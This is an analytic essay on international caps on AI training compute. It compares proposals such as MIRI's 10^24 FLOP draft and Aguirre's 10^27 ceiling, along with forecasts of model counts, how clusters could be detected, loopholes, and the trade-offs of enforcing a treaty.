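Developers don't have to publish training compute, so Epoch has to search for large models and estimate how much they used. To list the models above 10^25, it reviewed every recent release from companies known to own enough chips, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known developers, it looked through benchmark rankings, including Chinese ones, for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25.

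The best estimates use details that developers disclose, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Others rely on the training hardware. For example, the public table *Compute-intensive models* puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on its training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statement that it took around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2.

If a developer discloses neither, Epoch infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Epoch labels the estimates for only nine of the 33 models "high-precision", and eight models have no figure. It included those eight because their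 performance and their developers' chip holdings make a run below the threshold unlikely. Six of the 33 are within 20% of the threshold, so correcting a small error could take any of them off the list.

Some models on the list may therefore not belong there, but the list probably omits more models than it wrongly includes. A model that a company uses only internally never appears. New models reach the database months late, so Kumar and Manning excluded 2024 data when fitting their forecast. Both forecasts also rely on Epoch's database of "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, record-setting or historically important. Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 new notable models from 2023.

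A model near the frontier almost always qualifies as notable, but a model a hundred times smaller often doesn't. Of the 324 models above 10^23, only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch warns that the true total at such a level could easily be four times its projection. The undercount is therefore small at 10^26 and large at 10^23. As a result, the real gap between the number of models covered by a high cap and a low one is wider than in the published forecasts.

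The counts also treat a model and its later versions as one. Epoch counts DeepSeek-R1 together with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes post-training above 10^23 FLOP a separate violation, so inspectors would have to look for runs that nobody has counted.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) credits a model to every country where its authors' institutions are based, so the country totals add up to more than the number of models. Even so, models at this scale are clearly coming from more places. In October 2024, Epoch AI credited 14 models above 10^23 to the European Union and 6 to the United Kingdom. A later edition, *Data on AI Models*, gives 45 and 41.

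European regulators should eventually have better figures than Epoch. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 condition or the developer learns that it will. But these notifications don't seem to be listed publicly, and they wouldn't cover models that nobody offers in Europe.

### Finding the sites

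An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so large clusters are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of them uses about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and needs its own substation and a great deal of cooling equipment. Epoch AI already tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images and permits. A site with 10,000 chips uses about 14 megawatts and can probably be found too. A site with 1,000 chips uses 1.4 megawatts, less than many hospitals, so it is unclear whether it could be found. Fewer than 100 chips fit into a few racks in an ordinary server room and are difficult to find.

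These sizes are almost exactly what a 100-day run needs at 10^27, 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI likewise says that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24. It concedes that practical monitoring is a reason to prefer higher thresholds, but says it gave this reason little weight.

Inspectors would have to look at clusters somewhat smaller than the table suggests, since a violator can use fewer chips for longer. Ten thousand H100s reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three years, so to enforce a cap of 10^27, inspectors might watch only sites with more than 10,000 chips. Epoch AI's database of existing clusters and supercomputers has more than 500 entries, many of them much smaller than that, so the list would be manageable. A cap of 10^24 would mean watching far smaller clusters. One hundred H100s reach it in under four months, which is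 why Scher and colleagues require monitoring of any cluster larger than sixteen H100s.

That rule would cover many places that have never trained a frontier model. Scher and colleagues give examples of what would count: three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, a pod of 32 of Google's TPUs, and every supercomputer. Many universities own at least that much hardware, as do weather services and physics laboratories. They could keep using the machines, but under inspection. The accompanying restrictions on research would also bind individuals, though Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research.

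MIRI admits that even under this strict rule, a cluster of sixteen H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Such a cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on post-training older models, in about ten weeks. A developer could take an open-weight model trained before the agreement and break the limit on hardware that nobody inspects. Closing this gap would require monitoring even smaller clusters or relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

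A low cap also makes the largest data centres harder to police, although they are easy to find. From outside, a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about four months, so an inspector making occasional visits would have a good chance of noticing it. The same chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three hours, and to rule that out, inspectors would need continuous access or tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first and using on-chip mechanisms later.

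Chips that have already gone missing are another problem. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips, though trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 chips. If the buyers put them all in one place, they could run one project of 10^27 FLOP but would probably be noticed. If they spread the chips over 800 sites, they could do a 10^24 FLOP run at each site in about 100 days.

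A high cap needs few signatories and covers a short list of visible buildings, while a low cap needs many governments to cooperate and inspectors to search for hardware that would fit in a basement. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would probably always miss some sites, however hard they searched. A low cap therefore relies on MIRI's bet that the training runs at those sites wouldn't be dangerous.

### How quickly a fixed level fills up

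When only a few developers have reached a compute level, others soon follow. The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only models released within that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
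| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Kumar and Manning start with all the computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that, to training released models. They then divide this training compute by model size, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run took about 90% of training compute and models in the next tenfold band took about 9%. Finally, they assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total, and repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different draws.

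Epoch instead starts from the largest training run, which it projects from spending on hardware, chip prices and the length of runs. It expects this run to grow 4.6-fold a year, and assumes that the compute of other notable models will be distributed below it as it has been since 2010. For 10^26 FLOP, the two methods give similar counts for the end of 2026, 24 models and about 30, but a year later they give 47 and about 80. Epoch expects 235 models above 10^26 by 2030, or 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

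Neither forecast has had a hard test yet. The model counts for 2020 to 2023 all fall within Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges, which they consider strong support. But they fitted their method to data from those same years, and some of the ranges are very wide. For models above 10^23 in 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the observed number was 54. The upward trend is safer to rely on than any single number, since under both methods the number of new models above a fixed level rises each year.

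Both forecasts assume there is no cap, so they show roughly how many models a cap would prevent, and therefore how much pressure there would be to break or renegotiate it. A cap of 10^27 agreed at the end of 2025 would have prevented about 27 models by the end of 2028, while a cap of 10^26 would have prevented about 74. These numbers need adjusting before they can be compared with existing laws. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that European and American rules wouldn't apply to models trained and released only in China, and that the EU may not count video generators as general-purpose models. A worldwide cap on all training would include both.

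Someone could also break a fixed cap in more places as the supply of AI chips grows. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew at that rate for two more years, one quarter's supply would fill about 100 clusters able to reach 10^27 in 100 days, compared with 17 in 2026.

### A level that moves with the largest run

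Regulators can avoid a growing caseload by defining the level relative to the largest training run at the time. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and applies its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, or 6 to 8 if the cutoff were about a third of the largest run's compute. The forecasts are uncertain, ranging from 6 to 35 models a year for the tenfold band, but the median for that band hardly changes over the period, while the number of models above 10^25 more than triples.

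A level that moves with the largest training run works for a reporting threshold, which aims to direct a limited number of inspectors to the models most likely to show something new. Even then, the regulator has to know the compute of the largest run, which developers keep secret. And when one company trains a much larger model, its competitors' models drop out of the band without having become any safer. Kumar and Manning accept that a moving level makes sense only if risk depends partly on how close a model is to the frontier. If a certain amount of compute is dangerous in itself, the regulator should keep watching every model above it.

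A cap can't constrain developers if it rises with the largest training run so far. If a treaty allowed runs up to ten times larger than the previous largest, each developer that used the full allowance would raise the limit for the next one, and after three rounds the limit would be a thousand times higher. To prevent this, negotiators have to tie the cap to the largest run on a particular date, as the 2023 open letter did with GPT-4, which makes the cap a fixed number.

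A cap would also stop a relative reporting threshold from rising. The count in Kumar and Manning's forecast stays near 15 because the threshold rises with the largest run. If an agreement held the largest run at 10^25, the tenfold band below it would stay at 10^24 to 10^25. More developers could afford a run in that band each year, so the inspectors' caseload would grow as it does with a fixed threshold.

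## Caps set below current frontier training runs

A cap below the frontier forbids training runs as large as some that developers have already carried out. Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal and MIRI's 2025 draft both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Miotti would keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve, whereas MIRI would try to stop them from improving.

### A cap that falls over time

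Under Miotti's proposed treaty, states would ban both militaries and civilians from developing, transferring, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The ban would cover existing models such as GPT-4. The safety rules for systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP could include forecasts of a model's dangerous abilities and numerical estimates of its risks.

The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they take. Someone who built either with 10^20 FLOP would break the treaty, but inspectors would have no reason to look at such a small run, so in practice they could enforce only the compute limits.

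The treaty's yearly reviews are meant to lower those limits as algorithms improve. A new international agency could also adjust them, and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Each state would have to rehearse stopping a training run in progress and cutting off access to a dangerous model.

The treaty doesn't limit research, so it can respond to better algorithms only by lowering the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours, and MIRI's *Summary*, a May 2026 digest of its draft agreement, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. By then, the cap would ban training runs that such a lab could finish within a day. Yearly reviews could keep the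 cap meaningful for a few years, but not for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

### What a developer could do under MIRI's draft

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets three limits. What a developer may do depends on the size of the training run and the age of the model, with a lower cap on further training of older models.

| Size of run | New model | Model from before the agreement | Runs of about this size |
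|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free | The s1 fine-tuning run, 2.5 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | One to ten weeks on sixteen H100s |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Forbidden | Llama 3 8B, about 7 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without an exemption | Forbidden without an exemption | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24 |

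Training runs below 10^22 would need no permission or inspection. Hobbyists could train small models, and companies could adapt existing ones to their own data. The limits on research would still apply, so nobody could lawfully use these runs to look for better general training methods.

Suppose a company wants to train a new general model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about six days on 1,000 H100s. American and Chinese inspectors have to approve the run before it starts, and either country can refuse or demand changes, even if the company is French or Indian. The draft's article on training sets no deadline for their decision. The company can also ask the agreement's technical body to pre-approve small changes it may want to make during training.

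Once training starts, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the unfinished model. If it finds worrying abilities, it can pause the run or a whole class of runs. It can also test the finished model to see what developers can now do with that much compute and whether the limits need to change.

The company may use only methods on the technical body's list, which covers network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting and generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips. The United States and China could each veto changes to the list. Inspectors check methods only in training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, so they would probably notice a secretly invented method only when someone used it in a run that large.

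The list leaves out prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's parameters. Developers could therefore keep building better tools and instructions for a permitted model, which can improve its performance a lot. However, the commentary on the research limits mentions algorithms for running models, so the technical body would have to decide which work on prompting counts as restricted research.

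Distillation is a bigger gap. The draft counts only the compute of the run itself, while Aguirre would also count the compute used to train the model that supplied the training data. Since distillation is an established method, the list would probably include it. A company could then ask to use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of a far larger one that existed before the agreement. The limits would allow this, though the inspectors could refuse.

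The cap on post-training has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They concede that nobody can stop people from using those, and aim only to prevent large modifications. But small modifications can still matter. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues studied, for example, typically took less than 1% of a model's original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23, which is just what the cap allows. The draft applies the cap to each post-training run and leaves unclear whether several runs on one model count together.

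### Exemptions for medicine, cars and safety tests

The draft's exemptions could cover safety evaluations, cars and medicine. The head of the technical body would grant exemptions, again subject to an American or Chinese veto, and could also presume approval for runs below 10^24 FLOP. The research limits make similar allowances for particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots that do specific tasks.

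Few specialised developers would have needed an exemption when MIRI wrote the draft, because Epoch AI knew of no medical or driving model trained with more than ten times the compute the cap would allow.

General models with medical uses are harder to classify. A language model trained on medical journals as well as general text might help doctors more than a narrow one, but might also be better at writing attack code. The draft gives no test for whether such a model counts as medical. A lenient technical body could let frontier training continue under a medical label, while a strict one could reject most of the models that people would want.

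### Yudkowsky, Soares and the campaign groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue for a halt in their 2025 popular book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book suggests that international monitoring should apply to anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. People could still own more than eight under this proposal if they were monitored.

The book's website also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Its *Article II* uses sixteen H100s as the yardstick for defining a chip cluster that needs monitoring, with almost the same wording and examples as the draft by Scher and colleagues. The two texts come from the same institute, so their agreement isn't independent support for the figure.

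Scher and colleagues mention that the technical body might one day have to lower the limit to eight H100s. Eight H100s need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and five months to reach 10^23, twice as long as sixteen. The change would matter less than it seems, because at the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured, better algorithms would cancel the added time in eight months.

PauseAI (2024), a proposal from an international protest group, called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It is unclear whether "powerful" refers to compute or ability. A compute limit at GPT-4's level would have been twenty times higher than MIRI's. A limit on ability would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, which is stronger than the original GPT-4 but was trained with about a seventh of the compute.

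By February 2025 PauseAI had dropped the comparison. PauseAI (2025) asks for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems" but specifies no level. A campaign can use that phrase for years without revising it, but inspectors would need a number. The closest thing to a number from the group is the 10^25 cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma.

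### Why MIRI chose a level just under DeepSeek-V3

Scher and colleagues set the cap at a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was the base model for DeepSeek-R1 and was near the state of the art in August 2025. They reason that models the size of DeepSeek-V3 built with mid-2025 methods appear safe, and that a somewhat lower cap leaves a safety margin as methods improve.

If training efficiency triples each year, then within about a year a run at the cap would match the effective compute of the run that produced gpt-oss-120B, and a single invention could close the gap sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size after the agreement would give a run at the cap more effective compute than the gpt-oss-120B run had.

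MIRI also wants to stop before any model can automate AI research. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) explains that such a model could undermine a plan based on large clusters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it may take only a few. An automated researcher could therefore work on a cluster of sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, and find methods that need less training compute. The draft's proposals to interview researchers and track where they work wouldn't reveal this work.

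The draft's other reason is uncertainty about where danger begins, which argues for a low cap only if the possible loss is very large.

Scher and colleagues also point out that states have agreed to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than 4,000 warheads. These treaties show that such limits are politically possible. But their parties could count the ships and warheads they gave up, whereas the 1963 test ban, another precedent in the draft, left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

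### What critics of a low cap object to

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. People could keep using existing models, so the benefits lost would be those of better general models.

The past year gives some idea of the size of that loss. If the draft had taken effect when MIRI published it in November 2025, it would almost certainly have prevented OpenAI from training GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic from training Claude Opus 5.5. The world would have avoided a model that OpenAI rates Critical for cyberattack. It would also have gone without the help that Astra gives approved defenders and the recent advances in mathematics, which OpenAI links to better general pre-training. Exemptions for cars and medicine wouldn't have saved those benefits. On this evidence,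 a low cap gives up large benefits and is justified only if it prevents something much worse than the cyberattacks of 2026.

A low cap is also hard to police. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They find that the first two tasks remain manageable as the cap falls, but the search for hidden chips breaks down. In their analysis, that search matters mainly when the agreement begins if states track every new chip.

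Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips already in circulation can't be traced to an owner, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen H100s. But AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose much of its value if nobody could replace it. The plan would be weakest in its first years, when developers would also know the most about current methods and have the strongest motive to cheat.

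Small clusters could also work together over the internet. If linking them lost no efficiency, 25 clusters of sixteen H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and 250 would reach 10^25. This would be illegal because the draft treats chips networked for a common job as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the link. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their size limit further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He acknowledges that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks, and a lower size limit would make tracking more intrusive. A high cap is harder to evade this way, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 25,000 such clusters about a month.

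The most common objection is that the cap depends on strict limits on research. The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish research that the technical body classed as prohibited. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview, but that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

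One proposed precedent is American controls on cryptography, where export rules held back development and use by private companies until 1996. The example is not very reassuring, since the rules ended and strong cryptography is now standard in phones.

A low cap depends on limits on algorithmic research, but that isn't a reason to prefer a high cap, because better algorithms loosen both. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take more than six years to become as loose as a cap of 10^27 is today. A low cap therefore gives states more time to find out whether research restrictions work. Supporters of a high cap need the same restrictions sooner, unless they believe danger is much further away.

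### Whether 10^24 still looks cautious

MIRI seems not to have changed the cap, since its May 2026 summary repeats all three limits (10^22, 10^23 and 10^24). In August, Barnett built his analysis on the draft by Scher and colleagues. He wrote that the cap must come down if catastrophically dangerous models can be trained below it, but proposed no new figure. The technical body could lower the cap between the agreement's review conferences, which take place every three years.

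MIRI expected to lose some margin before the agreement took effect. How much is left a year after the draft depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold, the cap now allows a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3. If it has fallen 60-fold, Scher's highest estimate, the cap allows a model that would have taken three times GPT-4's compute at the time of the draft, even with methods far better than GPT-4's.

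To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 3 × 10^23 at the slowest rate, 6 × 10^22 at a 16-fold rate, or 2 × 10^22 at the fastest. The last figure is only twice the level at which monitoring begins, so the range of training that is allowed but monitored would nearly disappear. The technical body would then largely lose its main way of observing how much developers can do with a given amount of compute.

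The faster rates are more relevant for dangers that current models already pose, because followers have a stronger model to imitate. The largest models of 2026 took roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, by the informal estimate used earlier. Without limits on research, developers could match their abilities under a cap of 10^24 in about six and a half years at threefold a year, two and a half years at 16-fold, and less than two years at 60-fold. These figures extrapolate from short trends, but they suggest that a cap meant to keep Astra's cyber skills from spreading can't safely stay at 10^24 for long.

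The cap looks more cautious as a safeguard against superintelligence. In August 2026, Barnett still described existing AI systems as not catastrophically dangerous, and some of them were trained with hundreds of times more compute than the cap allows. If he is right, a new model trained today with 10^24 FLOP is very unlikely to be a superintelligence.

His definition of catastrophic danger is broad, though, and includes models that could substantially help develop a directly dangerous system, or that someone could modify to do so. Since August, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 High in self-improvement, and METR has reportedly found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. Neither finding shows that a model can do AI research without people, but both make his judgement less secure. If existing models do meet his definition, lowering the cap on new training won't be enough, because the draft lets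 people keep running them.

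## Caps set above current frontier training runs

A cap above the frontier forbids only training runs larger than any that developers have carried out. The gap between the largest existing run and the cap is called headroom. Nobody has to cancel a run or withdraw a model when the agreement takes effect, and the cap constrains developers only once their training runs grow large enough to reach it.

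Few proposals for an international agreement set the cap above current frontier training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that they generally set lower thresholds than American and European lawmakers had chosen. One of them, a draft by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That ceiling was slightly higher than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, but Grok 4 used 20 times as much compute as the ceiling would allow. The two highest proposed ceilings are both 10^27 FLOP.

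### Aguirre's two ceilings

Anthony Aguirre proposed one of these caps, but he had earlier suggested a much lower threshold. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he suggested that about 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4, might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. GPT-4 already matched typical people on many intellectual tasks. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, or about 10^25 in 30 years.

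In the 2025 version the ceiling is 100 times higher. Aguirre's only stated reason for the new figure is that it exceeded the compute of any system then trained, and he allows that a larger or smaller number might be better. In his 2023 essay, he speculated that a tenfold difference in training could separate a three-year-old from a thirty-year-old. If so, raising the ceiling a hundredfold was a very large concession.

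He gives fuller reasons for having some ceiling on compute. Inspectors can check a number, and a few large chip companies could do most of the enforcement. He also expects the loss from a cap to be small, because people have barely begun to use existing general models and specialised systems need little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 1/100,000 as much compute as GPT-4. If superintelligence offers something these tools can't, people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely.

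The ceiling is meant only to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it probably won't stop AI that is powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on other rules for that. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence. They would need government approval of a safety plan before training and would have to guarantee a bound on the risk of major harm before release. Developers could avoid the stricter liability by staying at or below a tenth of the ceiling.

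Aguirre's second ceiling, 10^20 FLOP/s, limits how fast anyone may run a model. He argues that people can't supervise a system that works far faster than they do, and that many capable copies running in parallel could together amount to a superhuman system. But the ceiling is loose enough to allow about 25,000 copies of GPT-4, or fewer copies of a larger model, to work together at human speed. According to leaked figures that Aguirre cites, GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce a token. About seven tokens a second keep pace with human thought, so each copy would need about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

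The text is also somewhat unclear about what the first ceiling covers. The main provisions limit all the compute that goes into a model's output, including the training of every network that contributed, so a product that combined two models trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each would be illegal. But in the worked example at the end of the essay, the same figure limits only training.

### What headroom buys

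A cap set above current frontier training runs requires little of governments and companies when they sign. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Such a cap wouldn't require Anthropic to stop anything at first.

A cap above current training runs would still affect companies' investments, because they plan data centres years ahead. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. A company planning such a site for a run above the cap would lose part of its reason to build as soon as governments signed, although it could still use the chips to serve customers.

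Headroom also gives states time to build monitoring before anyone has a reason to cheat. They would start with new chips, which Barnett considers much easier to track than chips already sold. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Suppose states register every new chip from the day they sign, and the world's AI computing capacity grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning expect. After 17 months, registered chips would provide about 87% of capacity, and older, unregistered chips would provide the rest.

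States could use the same period to build verification and control features into chips. Aguirre wants hardware that a regulator can locate by timing its replies to signals, that connects only to approved chips, and that stops working unless the regulator keeps renewing its permission. In his example, any cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 H100s, would need this permission. The report by Fist and colleagues for the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

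Once the cap binds, inspectors have few places to watch. By the informal estimate used earlier, the largest runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so a cap ten times higher would be 1.3 × 10^28. To exceed it within three years, a violator would need about 137,000 H100s drawing roughly 190 megawatts.

A cap at ten times the size of today's largest training run would still prevent a great deal of growth in the long term. Without a cap, the largest run would be about 450 times today's size after four years if it kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI projects.

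### How long headroom lasts

If the cap is H times the largest existing run, and the largest run grows g-fold a year, the cap binds after

t = ln(H) / ln(g) years

If a cap is set at ten times the compute of current frontier training runs, and that compute grows fivefold a year, which rounds up Epoch's projection, frontier runs would reach the cap in about 17 months. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a doubling time of roughly six months, which is fourfold growth a year. The 3.6-fold rate used earlier comes from Epoch's data for the years since 2020.

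| Headroom at signature | 3.6-fold growth a year | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the largest run | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 22 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 43 months | 40 months | 34 months |

Raising a cap tenfold adds less than two years before frontier training runs reach it. If a treaty took two years to negotiate and ratify, a cap set at ten times the frontier when talks began could be at or below the frontier by the time it took effect, and would then meet the resistance its drafters had hoped to avoid.

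Growth in training compute could also slow because larger runs cost more. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a trend that would take single runs past $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the cost rises about sixfold in 17 months. If investors refused to pay, training runs would take longer to reach the cap and might never reach it.

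Training runs could have reached Aguirre's ceiling before his proposed monitoring was ready. When his essay appeared in March 2025, the largest run with a public estimate was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the ceiling was only about twice the frontier. If the trend continued, runs would reach it in six or seven months. His timetable gave the United States about a year to set up registration and rules for chip makers, before an international agreement. To reduce this risk, he would have the American government immediately ask companies not to start any run above the ceiling, but this depends on their cooperation.

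In fact the headroom seems to have lasted somewhat longer. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took hardly more compute than Grok 3, because developers were then getting large gains from post-training, which needed less compute. The headroom has probably disappeared since. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier worked example, 100,000 chips would perform 1.0 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Faster chips would raise this estimate, and lower utilisation would reduce it.

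This agrees with the informal estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 and with Kumar and Manning's median forecast, though none of the three is a measurement. Still, a cap of 10^27 signed today, the number *A Narrow Path* chose, would more likely sit at or just below the frontier than above it. Negotiators who want tenfold headroom now would need a ceiling of about 1.3 × 10^28, which developers would reach in the first half of 2028 at fivefold growth. That ceiling is almost exactly the worst cap in the illustrative example used to weigh benefit against risk, though the example leaves out evidence from existing models.

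### The case against a high cap

If the cap is above current frontier training runs, dangerous capabilities may appear before developers reach it. This could also happen under a low cap, but a high cap invites developers to attempt training runs larger than any so far. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if one of these runs produced a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it, and limits on training would matter less.

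Aguirre replies that licences and liability would catch dangerous models below the ceiling, and that an international agency could lower the ceiling. Licences are the better answer, because lowering the ceiling doesn't remove models already trained. Aguirre himself calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are safe, since their owners will want to use them and others will try to steal them. His plan therefore depends on regulators judging a model's danger before training, though the main attraction of a compute cap was avoiding that judgment.

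A high cap also leaves a violator with less progress to make before reaching dangerous capability. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* argues that each new model helps researchers build the next one faster, so the last stretch before dangerous capability will be quicker than the one before it. If developers have lawfully made most of the progress, a violator needs less time for the rest, and other states have less time to respond. However, the violator has to hide a much larger run. That is better protection than the extra response time under a lower cap as long as training a stronger model takes a huge cluster, but it is poor protection if AI help in research lets a violator replace chips with better methods.

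Better algorithms let developers train more capable models without exceeding a cap. Suppose a cap is ten times the compute of today's largest run, the largest run grows fivefold a year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. By the time the largest run reaches the cap, it would be equivalent to using about 48 times the compute of today's largest run with today's algorithms. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the lower end of Scher's estimate, the multiple is more than 500. After that, the effective compute allowed under the cap would keep growing at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency.

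Aguirre accepts this point, citing a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. He concedes that if frontier models behave the same way, a compute limit won't stay useful for very long, and he again proposes lowering the ceiling. But a ceiling set at ten times the largest existing run would have to drop below that run's compute within a few years just to stay as strict as it was at first. States would then have to argue over a low cap anyway, and more companies, with more money, would oppose it.

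Supporters can answer that a high cap involves so few companies that inspectors could examine their internal work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier laboratories and could read their messages, code and records of chip use. It argues that inspectors could verify a ban on autonomous AI research or limits on post-training. Such access could also slow the secret development of better algorithms at those companies, though it wouldn't cover university researchers or small firms. Each government would also have to let a rival's inspectors read its companies' most valuable code.

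Developers may also build more capable models without approaching the cap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed early that year that companies were shifting from larger pre-training runs to run-time reasoning, while lawmakers still assumed that progress came from scale. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have restrained nobody for a year or more while models improved greatly. Aguirre's speed limit applies to run-time reasoning, but at 10^20 FLOP/s it would rarely have restrained anyone either.

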